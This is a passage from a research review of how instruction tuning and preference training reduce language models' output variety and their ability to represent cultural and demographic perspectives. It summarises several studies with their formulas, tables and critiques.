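| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest losses came during supervised fine-tuning, which makes instruction tuning a more likely cause here than it was in *Grounding Gaps*. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the losses to this narrow source, an explanation that fits the theory.

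The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model, which retained only 38% of the base model's variety. Further fine-tuning on responses from a broader set of sources raised that to 62%, so instruction tuning can widen a model's output as well as narrow it. But the two datasets also differed in content and format, so the comparison cannot show that the number of sources caused the increase.

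DPO then removed 23 points from the Instruct line but only 4 from the Think line, which had little variety left to lose. On three mathematics and programming tasks, DPO slightly increased the Think model's variety. The final totals are similar, so a study of only the finished assistants could not have shown which stage reduced variety.

The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety, even though their developers used no KL penalty and, in theory, leaving it out should permit the most extreme collapse. Lambert points out in an online course on RLHF that the account of reinforcement learning as a pull toward a reweighted starting model holds only with the penalty. The more important explanation may be that training changed these models little, since the formula describes where training would end. They solved 50% to 61% of one set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared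 with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. In story writing, judges preferred them to the base model only about half the time.

Losing some of the variety was also an improvement. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the variety lost by removing wrong answers from the variety lost among right ones. Narrowing among right answers accounted for 83% of the loss on a test of following precise instructions and 57% to 64% in mathematics, but less than 10% on one programming test. A similar calculation would be difficult for question writing, which has no answer key. Judges preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, which suggests that some of the variety in the base model's stories was bad writing.

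The loss of variety was especially large on contested topics, where being limited to a single perspective matters most. The Think line lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, which the researchers used to test responses to these topics. Its responses still contradicted one another fairly often, and more than the Instruct model's did, but the researchers could not tell whether this reflected different viewpoints or confusion.

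### The same meaning in different words

Over training, the Think model's stories became more varied in wording but more alike in meaning. Word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Sixteen stories from the base model were equivalent to about seven distinct ones, and sixteen from the finished model to fewer than three.

Something similar happens between models. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models' responses to 279 open-ended English prompts, with at least 30 responses per model for each prompt. They calculated

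$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}},$$

where $D_{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance between two responses from the same model, $D_{\text{inter}}$ the distance between responses from different models, and $D_{\text{random}}$ the distance between responses picked at random across all prompts. A score of 1 means that another model's response is as similar as a second response from the same model.

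For overall meaning, the distances were 0.101 within models, 0.176 between models and 0.895 at random, giving a score of 0.905. For wording, measured by a standard count of shared word sequences, the score was only 0.341. The models also opened and closed their responses in distinctive ways. A preference for familiar text could explain this pattern, since base models trained on much the same writing would treat the same ideas as typical, but Qiu and colleagues did not test that.

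A comparison of training stages in two series of models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, gives some evidence that preference training narrows output. The distance in meaning between the two series' outputs fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning introduced many of the differences in format, and later stages increased some of them and reduced others. Both series come from Ai2, so similar data and methods may have contributed to the convergence.

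The measure of overall meaning is somewhat suspect, since two responses may score as similar mainly because they are about the same subject. When eight people rated 90 pairs of responses for similarity in meaning, their ratings correlated at only 0.417 with this whole-response measure, compared with 0.606 for one that matched individual sentences. Between 2024 and 2026, models in five families moved 10% closer by the whole-response measure but 9.6% further apart by the sentence-matching one. Karouzos and colleagues' percentages come from the same kind of whole-response measure, so the exact size of those losses is uncertain too.

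Questions can also differ in wording and still be equally inward-looking. For example, "How do British families divide household chores?" and "What role does each parent play in a typical UK home?" share almost no words, but both ask only about families in the UK.

### From rewarded answers to questions and abilities

The formula applies to responses that developers reward, and they seldom reward or penalize questions directly. As with instruction tuning, the exception is when a prompt asks for questions like those in CUEST. The list of questions is then the response, so the theory applies to the whole list.

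Even then, it does not predict which kind of question will become more common. Suppose a model starts out writing inward-looking lists 60% of the time. If 55% of raters prefer those, the share rises to 92% at $\beta = 10$. If 55% prefer outward-looking lists, the share of inward-looking ones falls to about 17%, and preference training has corrected the problem that Borah and colleagues describe. No one has reported which kind raters prefer. The list format also complicates this, because a model could settle on a single list of ten quite different questions.

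The formula also applies to each prompt separately. A persona prompt has its own starting probabilities and rewards, so a model that nearly always stresses personal choice by default might still stress family duty when told to answer as someone from Egypt. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot solve the loss of variety alone, but the change they tried was turning off the Think models' reasoning. In *Verbalized Sampling*, asking for several responses along with their probabilities recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety in creative writing. Changing the prompt can therefore recover at least some of the variety that seems lost.

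Even after such a recovery in story writing, a model may still be unable to represent another culture faithfully. In a real network, training on the default answer can also damage the answer given in another persona, an effect left out of a formula that treats each prompt separately. Dierking and colleagues test steerability directly by varying $\beta$ in experiments on cultural values.

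## Base and instruction-tuned models compared on cultural and group perspectives

The theory of preference training predicts that a model's output will narrow, but not which perspectives will remain. Several groups of researchers have studied this by giving the same cultural and social questions to base models and to the assistants built from them. Studies that don't also test versions saved between training stages can show only the effect of post-training as a whole. Nearly all of the studies examine the answers models give rather than the questions they ask.

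### Which country a model has in mind

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, tested models' default behaviour with questions that don't specify a place. One question asks the model to choose a region and say briefly what values shape family life there. Their collection, CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions), has 1,320 such questions in each of 24 languages, or 31,680 in all, on subjects from legends to commodity markets. They used GPT-4o-mini to identify the places in each answer, and it was 98% accurate on a sample of 264.

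Eight assistants chose a country where the language of the question is official 43% to 78% of the time, with Cohere's Command-R lowest and GPT-4o-mini highest. When they chose a foreign country, five of the eight chose Japan most often, and for a sixth Japan tied with the US for first. The preference for Japan was strong in English, where the models' 10,560 answers mentioned it 2,893 times, nearly as often as all the countries where English is official combined.

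An assistant that always uses Japan to illustrate English questions about family life has a narrow default, but not quite the one that Borah and colleagues described in CUEST. The assistant chooses a foreign country as its example, whereas the CUEST prompts named a country and so gave the models no such choice.

To find out when the preference arises, the researchers compared base models with assistants, using only the English questions. They reworded the prompts for this part as sentences to complete, since base models continue text. They counted the different places each model mentioned and measured how evenly it spread its references, using normalized entropy:

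$$H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log n}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of references to place $i$ and $n$ is the number of places. The result is 1 if a model mentions every place equally often and close to 0 if it nearly always mentions the same one.

Post-training usually made models mention more places but spread their references less evenly. Llama-3.1-8B mentioned 109 places before post-training and 174 after, while its entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.66 as more of its references went to the US and Japan. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues write that entropy fell for every model, though their figures show a tiny rise for Gemma-2-9B, from 0.70 to 0.71.

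The OLMo models show where the change happened. The number of places is in parentheses.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.74 (114) | 0.66 (145) | 0.64 (124) |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.74 (114) | 0.66 (121) | 0.68 (127) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 (102) | 0.63 (151) | 0.64 (158) |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 (88) | 0.65 (151) | 0.71 (161) |

Entropy fell most during supervised fine-tuning in every case, and Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data, rather than pretraining, are the main source of the bias. This agrees with Karouzos and colleagues' finding on variety in Olmo 3. In *Grounding Gaps*, by contrast, fine-tuning did not change the rate of follow-up questions, but preference training lowered it. Instruction tuning may narrow what a model talks about without changing how often it asks questions.

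The entropy scores can be misleading because they are divided by $\log n$. If $n$ is the number of places a given model mentioned, as is common, a model that adds a few rare places gets a lower score even though it is no more repetitive. Under that assumption, one can undo the division and express each score as the number of equally common places that would give the same spread. OLMo 2 32B then goes from about 31 places to 26 after fine-tuning and 37 in the finished assistant, which would make the assistant broader than the base model. The other three finished models stay well below their base versions. Fine-tuning therefore still narrows the range of places on this measure, but later training may sometimes reverse the narrowing.

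Pretraining probably matters too. Across the 24 languages, the assistants tended to mention more places in those that make up more of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages (rank correlation 0.84). A base model completing a sentence may not treat "choose the place" as a choice, so some of the difference between the versions could come from how each one handled the task.

### Following the custom or the person

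While CROQ shows which countries come up, *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) sets each scenario in a given country and tests how much weight the model gives to local customs. Two of these researchers also worked on CUEST. In one scenario, a guest at a meal in India wants to start while the food is hot, but local custom is to wait for the host. The model must choose between the custom and the guest's preference. The researchers built 318,720 versions of such dilemmas by varying the countries, ages and genders of the two people and which of them favored the custom.

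Post-training moved the models in different directions from their base versions, which suggests that it does not give every model the same outlook. Llama-3.1-8B moved strongly toward allowing the personal preference and Qwen-3-4B moved slightly that way, while DeepSeek-7B and especially Mistral-7B moved toward the custom. The post-trained Mistral model chose the custom more than 99% of the time.

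Borah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the developers' published descriptions. Meta says Llama's post-training aimed at helpfulness and safety, which might encourage a model to respect what an individual wants. Mistral presents its assistant mainly as a demonstration of fine-tuning. They rightly treat the explanation as only a possibility, because the descriptions are short and leave out the data, and with so few models almost any difference between them could fit the pattern.

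The instruction-tuned models all set customs aside more often in answers about Western and Latin American countries than in answers about South Asia, East Asia or the Middle East. Llama's answers allowed for personal preferences most often in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the US, and least often in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. This could reflect real differences in how strictly people keep to customs, or a stereotype about which people are free to have preferences.

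A survey gives some reason to distrust the stereotype. It asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the UK and the US what they would do in such situations and what others would consider appropriate. People agreed least when the scenario took place in their own country. They seem to see a custom as more negotiable when they know it well, so an assistant that applies it rigidly judges more like an outsider.

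The assistants were also poor at recognizing which situations people disagreed about. Even for the best of them, GPT-5.4-mini, the correlation between the variation in its answers and the variation in people's was only 0.24. Giving a model the participant's country, age and gender reduced the average error in matching how often people allowed the preference from 0.188 to 0.146 for Qwen, but raised it from 0.092 to 0.128 for DeepSeek. GPT-5's NormAd score was also lower when the country was named, though a fault in the test may explain this. None of these results compares how an assistant and its base model respond to such cues, which a test of steerability requires.

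### Judging a comment as someone else would

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models, using 23 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families, including 11 matched pairs. On a five-point scale, the models rated how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were. They did this both without a profile and when told to judge as someone of a given gender, age, race or education level, or a combination of two of these.

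For comparison, the researchers had 43,402 ratings of the same 7,210 texts by 971 people whose backgrounds were known. The groups are demographic and the texts are all in English, so the study provides little direct evidence about national cultures. It does test whether a model can judge texts as another kind of person would.

People within a group disagree, so there is no single right rating for a model to reproduce. The researchers instead compared the whole spread of a model's ratings, taken from the probabilities it gave to the five answer letters, with the whole spread of the group's. If $p_j$ is the model's probability for rating $j$ and $q_j$ is the share of the group who chose it, the Earth Mover's Distance is

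$$\text{EMD}(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left| \sum_{j \le k} p_j - \sum_{j \le k} q_j \right|.$$

This is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one spread into the other, multiplied by how many steps along the scale it has to travel. The largest possible distance is 4, when the model puts everything at one end and the group is entirely at the other. The similarity score is therefore

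$$s = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}(p,q)}{4},$$

which runs from 0 for opposite extremes to 1 for a perfect match.

In the researchers' example, four men rated an angry, profane comment about laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies. Two gave it a 2 for offensiveness and two gave it a 3. With the profile of a man, Llama 70B gave the five ratings probabilities of 0.12, 0.46, 0.28, 0.13 and 0.01. Adding up from the bottom of the scale gives:

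| Share of ratings at or below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B with the man's profile | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| The four men | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gap | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The gaps add up to 0.35, so the score is 1 − 0.35/4, or 0.91. Without a profile, the model rated the comment as more offensive than the men did, and the same calculation gives a score of 0.76.

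Four women also rated the comment. Two gave it a 1, one a 3 and one a 5. Their average is the same as the men's, so comparing averages would show no difference between the two groups. Given a woman's profile, the model assigned an 84% probability to the lowest rating. It scored 0.67, hardly better than the 0.64 it gets with no profile, because it predicted the ratings of the women who took no offense but missed the one who was very offended.

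### Closer to people in general, less faithful to groups

When given no profile, every assistant rated more like White raters than Black or Asian raters, and more like college graduates than people with less education. Post-training does not seem to have created this default, since the average gap in similarity between White and Black raters was larger for base models (0.089) than for assistants (0.047). Both gaps shrink somewhat after adjusting for the different numbers of raters. Without a profile, the assistants were also 0.077 closer than the base models to the raters overall. The default did change for age, with base models generally closest to the oldest raters and most assistants closest to the youngest.

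The profiles brought 10 of the 11 base models closer to the groups named, by 0.014 on average, but helped only five of the 12 assistants, left two unchanged and made five worse. Base models spread their probability more evenly, which can make them look better than they are on a measure like this one, so the researchers also checked how often a model's most likely rating was the group's most common one. On that test, the base models' gain was larger, at 0.032, and the assistants' was still about zero.

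The effect of a profile on the assistants also varied by group. When told to judge as a member of a group, they came closer to the judgments of men, White raters, and people with a college degree or a high-school education. They moved further from those of women, Asian raters, people with graduate degrees and, most of all, Black raters, for whom the change was −0.033. Base models moved closer to every group.

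The profiles made the assistants worse mostly in ratings of offensiveness, where the change was −0.074 for Black raters, −0.035 for women and for Asian raters, and −0.087 for Black women. No minority profile made the assistants worse in ratings of politeness.

Occhipinti and colleagues attribute the harm to stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but the profile of a Black person raised the assistants' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the profile of a woman raised the assistants' ratings by 0.039. The assistants seem to have overestimated how offensive these groups found the comments.

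The base models' improvement may not reflect any information about the group's perspective. They overrated offensiveness to begin with, and most profiles lowered their ratings, which would have brought them closer to nearly everyone's.

One way around this is to ask whether a model separates two groups by the right amount. Subtracting the average shift for the White profile from the shift for the Black profile gives the following differences, which are approximate because the groups did not all rate the same texts:

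| What the models rated | Real difference, Black minus White raters | Base models | Assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Intimacy | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.047 |
| Politeness | 0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |

The base models estimated the difference between groups almost exactly for offensiveness, and the assistants did so for intimacy, but both got its direction wrong for politeness. In all three rows, the assistants distinguished the groups more sharply than the base models did. The assistants could therefore still respond to a profile, and post-training apparently made them respond more strongly. That helps when the base model understates the difference between groups, and hurts when the base model already gets its size right or has its direction wrong.

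### When people agree and when they divide

A model that commits firmly to one answer can still predict people well, as long as they mostly agree. Suppose one model predicts that 90% of a group will choose the first of two options, whatever the question, and a second model always predicts 60%. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between predicted and actual shares, would be:

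| How people actually split | Distance from the 90–10 prediction | Distance from the 60–40 prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 95–5 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 55–45 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, found roughly this contrast between assistants and base models. They combined 20 sets of survey questions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and psychological tests, with participants from more than 130 countries, and had 45 models predict how a described group would answer. Their score is

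$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right),$$

where $P$ is how people answered, $Q$ is the model's prediction, $U$ is an even split among the options and TVD is the total variation distance. A perfect prediction scores 100 and one no better than an even split scores 0. In practice the researchers divide by the average for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people really do split evenly.

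Across 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training raised the score by as much as 40 points on questions where people nearly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as opinion became more divided, with a correlation of −0.94, and vanished where the normalized entropy of people's answers was about 0.8. On a question with two options, that is a split of about 76% to 24%. The base models did better when opinion was more evenly divided than that, which is also when a model most needs to represent several perspectives on a country's cultural questions.

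The researchers then tried to separate the cost of narrower predictions from everything else post-training does. Let $X$ be 1 for an assistant and 0 for a base model, $M$ the entropy of its predictions and $Y$ its score. Leaving out the control variables, they fitted

$$M = \alpha + aX, \qquad Y = \gamma + c'X + bM.$$

The effect through entropy is $a \times b$. They estimated that post-training lowers entropy by 0.11 and that each unit of entropy adds 15.60 points, so the assistants lose 1.74 points (the product differs slightly because of rounding). The remaining effect, $c'$, was a gain of 6.46 points, perhaps because assistants follow instructions better, which left a net gain of 4.72 points. Accordingly, the best predictors were assistants, led by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 40.8, while the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9.

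These estimates depend on how the researchers obtained the predictions. They read a base model's predictions from its token probabilities but asked the assistants to state percentages, because the assistants did much worse when judged by token probabilities, often scoring far below zero. Stating percentages lets an assistant describe disagreement that its own answers would not show. The 1.74 points may therefore understate how much post-training narrows the answers a model gives in ordinary use, and part of the 6.46-point gain may come from the change of method. Occhipinti and colleagues, by contrast, read token probabilities from every model, so their assistants might have described Black raters' judgments more accurately if asked for percentages.

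The three OLMo 2 models make it possible to compare training stages:

| Size | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Scores fell after supervised fine-tuning at every model size. This is consistent with instruction tuning weakening perspective-taking, but the method of obtaining predictions also changed at this stage. The method then stayed the same, so the effect of DPO is easier to interpret. DPO lowered the smallest model's score by 8 points but raised the 13B model's by 30 and the 32B model's by more than 8. Like Rao and colleagues' results on NormAd, this makes it hard to blame preference training in general for a poor grasp of other people's perspectives.

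Supervised fine-tuning need not favor consensus either. Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for Meta's own assistant. Like a base model, it did better as people's answers became more divided. The content of the training examples seems to matter more than the training method.

Hu and colleagues also tested five leading assistants on narrower groups, such as people of a certain age or religion, using the questions on which the groups differed most. All five scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower than when they predicted the general population's answers to the same questions. The drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were and 1.2 points for groups defined by gender. The comparison included no base models, so it shows a weakness in current steering methods but not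 its cause.

### Strong personas and accurate ones

Some earlier evidence points the other way and suggests that post-training makes models much easier to steer. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, told 16 models to answer as a person with particular values, for example someone who attaches extreme importance to individualism. The models then completed standard questionnaires on personal values, on Hofstede's cultural dimensions and on personality. If $s_d$ is the score on dimension $d$, from 0 to 1, and $P$ is the set of dimensions the prompt tried to raise, the model's controllability is

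$$C_P = \operatorname{mean}_{d \in P}(s_d) - \operatorname{mean}_{d \notin P}(s_d),$$

averaged over all the perspectives tested. A model that scores 0.9 on individualism and 0.6 on the other dimensions has a controllability of 0.3 for that perspective.

These are the results for six of the models, with the best way of wording the prompt for each:

| Model | Personal values | Cultural values |
|---|---|---|
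| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 0.681 | 0.184 |
| GPT-4 | 0.518 | 0.258 |
| Upstage's instruction-tuned LLaMA, 66B | 0.520 | 0.265 |
| LLaMA 65B, a base model | 0.092 | 0.082 |
| StableVicuna | 0.066 | 0.005 |
| RedPajama chat model | 0.000 | 0.000 |

GPT models trained with RLHF were among the easiest to steer, and Upstage's LLaMA was far easier to steer than Meta's base model of about the same size. But StableVicuna and the RedPajama chat model, which are also assistants, barely responded to the prompts. Some kinds of post-training may help a model understand an instruction to answer as someone else, but evidently not all do. The study was not designed to compare matched pairs, and the models differ in age, data and quality.

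The measure also rewards exaggeration. A model that caricatures an individualist scores higher than one that answers as real individualists do, because nobody compared the answers with people's. Occhipinti and colleagues would count the same exaggeration as an error. The two studies are therefore compatible. Assistants may take up a named perspective more forcefully than base models while representing the people who hold it less accurately. The sharper distinctions between Black and White raters in the assistants' ratings fit this reading.

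Kovač and colleagues also found that irrelevant context could change the values a model expressed. After short simulated conversations about chess, grammar, poetry, history or jokes, ChatGPT's answers differed significantly on all ten personal values and all six cultural ones. Presenting the questions as computer code also changed its answers. Any measurement of a model's default values may depend on the format of the prompt. This is a particular problem when comparing base models with assistants, because the two often need different formats.

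### Knowing how cultures resemble one another

*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also found evidence in favor of instruction tuning. It examined eight models' knowledge of how 170 countries resemble and differ from one another. Instruction-tuned models came closer to the human pattern than older models did, and larger models were not consistently better.

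MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes the work in *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026). The researchers asked each model the same question about every country and recorded the probability it gave each possible answer. They compared these probabilities across countries to map which countries the model treated as similar. They did this for nine subjects and described each map with two numbers, one for how many distinct patterns it contained and one for how far countries shared them.

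Currencies, for example, should show many patterns with little overlap, because most countries have their own. National dishes should also vary but overlap more, because neighboring countries often share ingredients and ways of cooking. As a human baseline, 80 people from 16 world regions ranked the nine subjects by how much they expected answers to differ between countries. All eight models treated food much like currency, as though each country had a separate cuisine. Such a model could name the right dish for every country and still compare countries poorly, and outward-looking questions sometimes make such comparisons.

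The favorable comparison is weak evidence about the effect of instruction tuning. The only older model that MBZUAI names is GPT-2, which treated all countries as alike on every subject. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, while the Gemma and Llama models MBZUAI describes have at least two billion. Its pretraining data also differs from theirs, so its failure can't be used to isolate the effect of tuning. A fair test would apply the same maps to the base versions of the Llama and Gemma models.

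Unusually, the study's second experiment connects cultural knowledge with the questions a model asks. GPT-4o played users looking for a breakfast recipe, with personas taken from ten real volunteers, and six models advised them in 1,200 conversations. A judging model rated how well the final recipe suited the user and how much effort the adviser had made to understand them first. The Llama models, which had done well on the maps, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. Gemma models did worse, despite good results on ordinary tests of cultural facts.

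This gives some support to the idea that models with a weak grasp of other cultures also tend to ask poor questions, though the models differ in many other ways, and asking what someone likes for breakfast is not the same as being curious about another society. Seven of the volunteers also read a sample of the conversations. Their rankings broadly agreed with the judging model's, but they found the recipes repetitive and full of clichés. Aya-8B improved only when its prompt explicitly encouraged it to ask about the user's background, so it could evidently use such questions but did not ask enough of them by default.

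## Training models toward one side of a cultural disagreement

To isolate the effect of one-sided training, Dierking and colleagues did their own training rather than comparing finished assistants with their base versions. They trained each copy of a model toward one side of a cultural disagreement and tested at intervals whether it could still answer as the other side would.

### Twelve versions of each model

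The disagreements come from *CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), an existing benchmark of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students checked and revised them. Each question has two answers, one for each end of one of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. For example, one question about power distance, or how far people accept unequal authority, asks how the respondent would handle disagreements with a team leader at work. The first answer is to conform, because leaders have more experience, and the second is to debate the point, because every member's view is valuable.

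Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose the more hierarchical answer to the power-distance questions only about 24% of the time. But when they gave it 60 questions from the benchmark without answers to choose from, it presented both sides evenly in five-sixths of its responses. A forced choice can make a model's default look more one-sided than it would be in conversation.

Dierking and colleagues used 1,417 questions for training and held out 1,536 for testing. The test set contained all the questions about work and family and a third of those on other subjects. The team-leader question presumably falls under work, so the models would not have trained on it, although they would have trained on questions about authority in other settings, such as schools.

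For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each end, for a total of twelve runs per model. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama-3.1 with RLHF, varying the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They call the starting models "base models", but GPT-4.1 mini is an assistant that OpenAI had already released. The experiment therefore shows the effect of additional one-sided training, which may differ from what happens when a developer first turns a base model into an assistant.

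### Default, steerability and recognition

The main tests show a model the question with its two answers labeled A and B, then read off the probability of each letter. Each test runs twice, with the answers in both orders, so that a general preference for "A" cancels out. If $P_1(v)$ and $P_2(v)$ are the probabilities of the letter for answer $v$ in the two orders, the answer's score is

$$\bar{s}(v) = \frac{P_1(v) + P_2(v)}{2},$$

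and the answer with the higher score counts as the model's choice. Suppose a model gives "conform" a probability of 90% when it is option A and 40% when it is option B, with the rest going to "debate". "Conform" scores 0.65 and wins.

There are three measures:

- The default is the answer the model chooses when the prompt names no view.
- Steerability requires the model to choose the matching answer when told to follow one view, and to switch when told to follow the other.
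- Recognition requires it to identify which answer fits a stated view, again for both views, without saying which it prefers.

Dierking and colleagues report averages rather than results for single questions. For a model trained toward deference, those averages suggest that the team-leader question would typically go like this:

| Prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No view named | Debate | Conform |
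| Told to respect hierarchy | Conform | Conform |
| Told to favor equal standing | Debate | Conform |
| Asked which answer fits respect for hierarchy | Conform | Conform |
| Asked which answer fits equal standing | Debate | Conform |

On this question, the model passes the tests for steerability and recognition before training but fails both afterwards. Each test has two parts. A model that guessed at random would pass about 25% of the time, and one that always gave the same answer would never pass.

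The steering instruction tells the model to follow the stated principle without exception and that any other answer is wrong. It is also abstract, since the prompts name no country and tell the model not to assume a nationality. A persona prompt like the ones in CUEST names a country, so the model must first infer what people there tend to value.

### One-sided fine-tuning

Before training, Llama-3.1 was steerable on 88% of the test questions and passed the recognition test on 76%. Its default answer matched the side chosen for training 50% of the time, which was guaranteed because the average includes a training run toward each end of every dimension. After three passes through the training questions, the models chose the trained side by default on essentially every question. They were steerable on 0.9% of questions and passed the recognition test on 11%.

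Steerability fell quickly, to 27% after 48 updates of one question each. In most dimensions it fell faster when training went against the starting model's leaning, as it did for deference. The effect also extended to subjects absent from the training data. On questions about work and family, the trained side won 99% of the time and steerability was about 1%.

These scores have a technical weakness. During the training of Llama and Gemma, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two full answer sentences and used the loss

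$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{P(\text{target})}{P(\text{target}) + P(\text{other})}.$$

The loss depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. A model that gives the sentences probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.0009 and 0.0001, so the objective doesn't stop probability from moving to other text. In three of the twelve Llama runs, including the one toward deference, the probability on the expected answers fell close to zero, so the measured "choice" in those runs compares two answers the model would almost never write. This doesn't explain the main result, though, because steerability was no higher than 0.9% even in the six runs where the letters A and B kept at least 80% of the probability.

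### Answers in the models' own words

The researchers also removed the answer options and asked Llama-3.1 to explain its view in a few sentences. GPT-5.6-Luna rated each response on a seven-point scale, where 4 is balanced and 7 is complete agreement with the view in question.

| Measure | Start | After 48 updates | After 1,314 updates | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability on two-choice questions | 88% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
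| Written default, agreement with the trained side | 4.00 | 5.54 | 6.11 | 6.09 |
| Written response when told to take the opposing side | 6.28 | 5.94 | 4.89 | 5.12 |

The default carried over strongly to written responses, even though the models had trained only on choosing between two given answers. Steerability declined later and much less in written responses than on two-choice questions. After 1,314 updates, the models chose the trained side on almost every two-choice question, whatever the instruction, but they still argued mildly for the opposing side in writing when instructed to. On the team-leader question, for example, a model told to favor equal standing might select "conform" but write a paragraph in favor of speaking up.

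The 0.9% figure therefore greatly overstates how much the models had lost. Their written support for the opposing side still fell by about half, from 2.28 points above balanced to 1.12, while their support for the trained side stayed high when they were told to take it. GPT-4.1 mini showed a similar delay. In a sample of 75 responses at each checkpoint, its written steerability stayed high through most of training and dropped at the last two checkpoints.

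### Weaker penalties and divided raters

The theory of preference training predicts that a higher $\beta$, which weakens the penalty, will make a model's default more one-sided, but it makes no prediction about steerability.

With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's default became almost completely one-sided at every $\beta$ tested. Steerability stayed above 80% at $\beta = 0.5$ but fell below 25% at $\beta = 20$. The result at $\beta = 0.5$ is the study's clearest evidence that a model can have an extreme default and still take up the opposing view when asked.

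The results for RLHF were less consistent. Llama-3.1 chose the trained side by default 52% of the time at $\beta = 5$, 69% at $\beta = 20$ and 92% at $\beta = 1000$. On the two-choice questions, steerability fell during training at every value of $\beta$, and fell faster at higher values. But in written responses, the models with some of the strongest penalties (low $\beta$) were the least steerable by the end, with an average rating of 4.31 at $\beta = 10$ compared with 5.38 at $\beta = 1000$. Steerability in written responses declined with the length of training rather than with $\beta$.

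The penalty may have failed to protect those models because, like the fine-tuning loss, it depended only on the relative probabilities of the two answers. At $\beta = 10$, the combined probability of the letters A and B fell from more than 90% before training to 13%. The judge also rejected about 30% of the written responses as malformed. These changes have little to do with cultural values, so general damage may partly explain the models' low steerability.

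In other RLHF runs, the researchers flipped the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions, to imitate raters who disagree. These are the results for the default:

| Labels favoring the trained side | Default at $\beta = 5$ | Default at $\beta = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

At $\beta = 1000$, a minority of 25% had no visible effect on the outcome. The reward models had learned the majority's general position and applied it to nearly every question, including those labeled with the opposite position. Minority views can therefore disappear in the reward model, before the step that exaggerates small differences in reward.

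Dierking and colleagues suggest that tiny reward gaps, typically 0.01 or less, kept the 55–45 runs from collapsing as much as the others. But at $\beta = 1000$ even a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A better explanation may be that these reward models often favored the minority's side. When the researchers' figures are averaged, the models favored the majority's side on only about two-thirds of the test questions, close to the 70% default that resulted.

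### Can't or won't

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which answer fits the requested view, or because it can tell but won't choose that answer. Dierking and colleagues used the recognition test to separate the two. When a model fails the steering test on a question, they count the failure as "won't" if the model passes the recognition test and "can't" if it fails that too.

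In most failures, the model could not recognize the right answers, and recognition often declined at about the same rate as steerability. On a smaller set of questions, the model recognized the right answers but did not follow the instructions.

The label "can't" may be too strong. The trained Llama models passed the recognition test on 11% of questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests they usually picked the same answer whichever view the prompt described. The recognition prompt shows the same kind of question and pair of answers as the training prompts, so a model with a strong enough tendency to pick "conform" could fail the test while still having the information needed to pass it. The written responses support this reading, since a model that could no longer tell the two views apart would have trouble arguing for the one it was asked to take.

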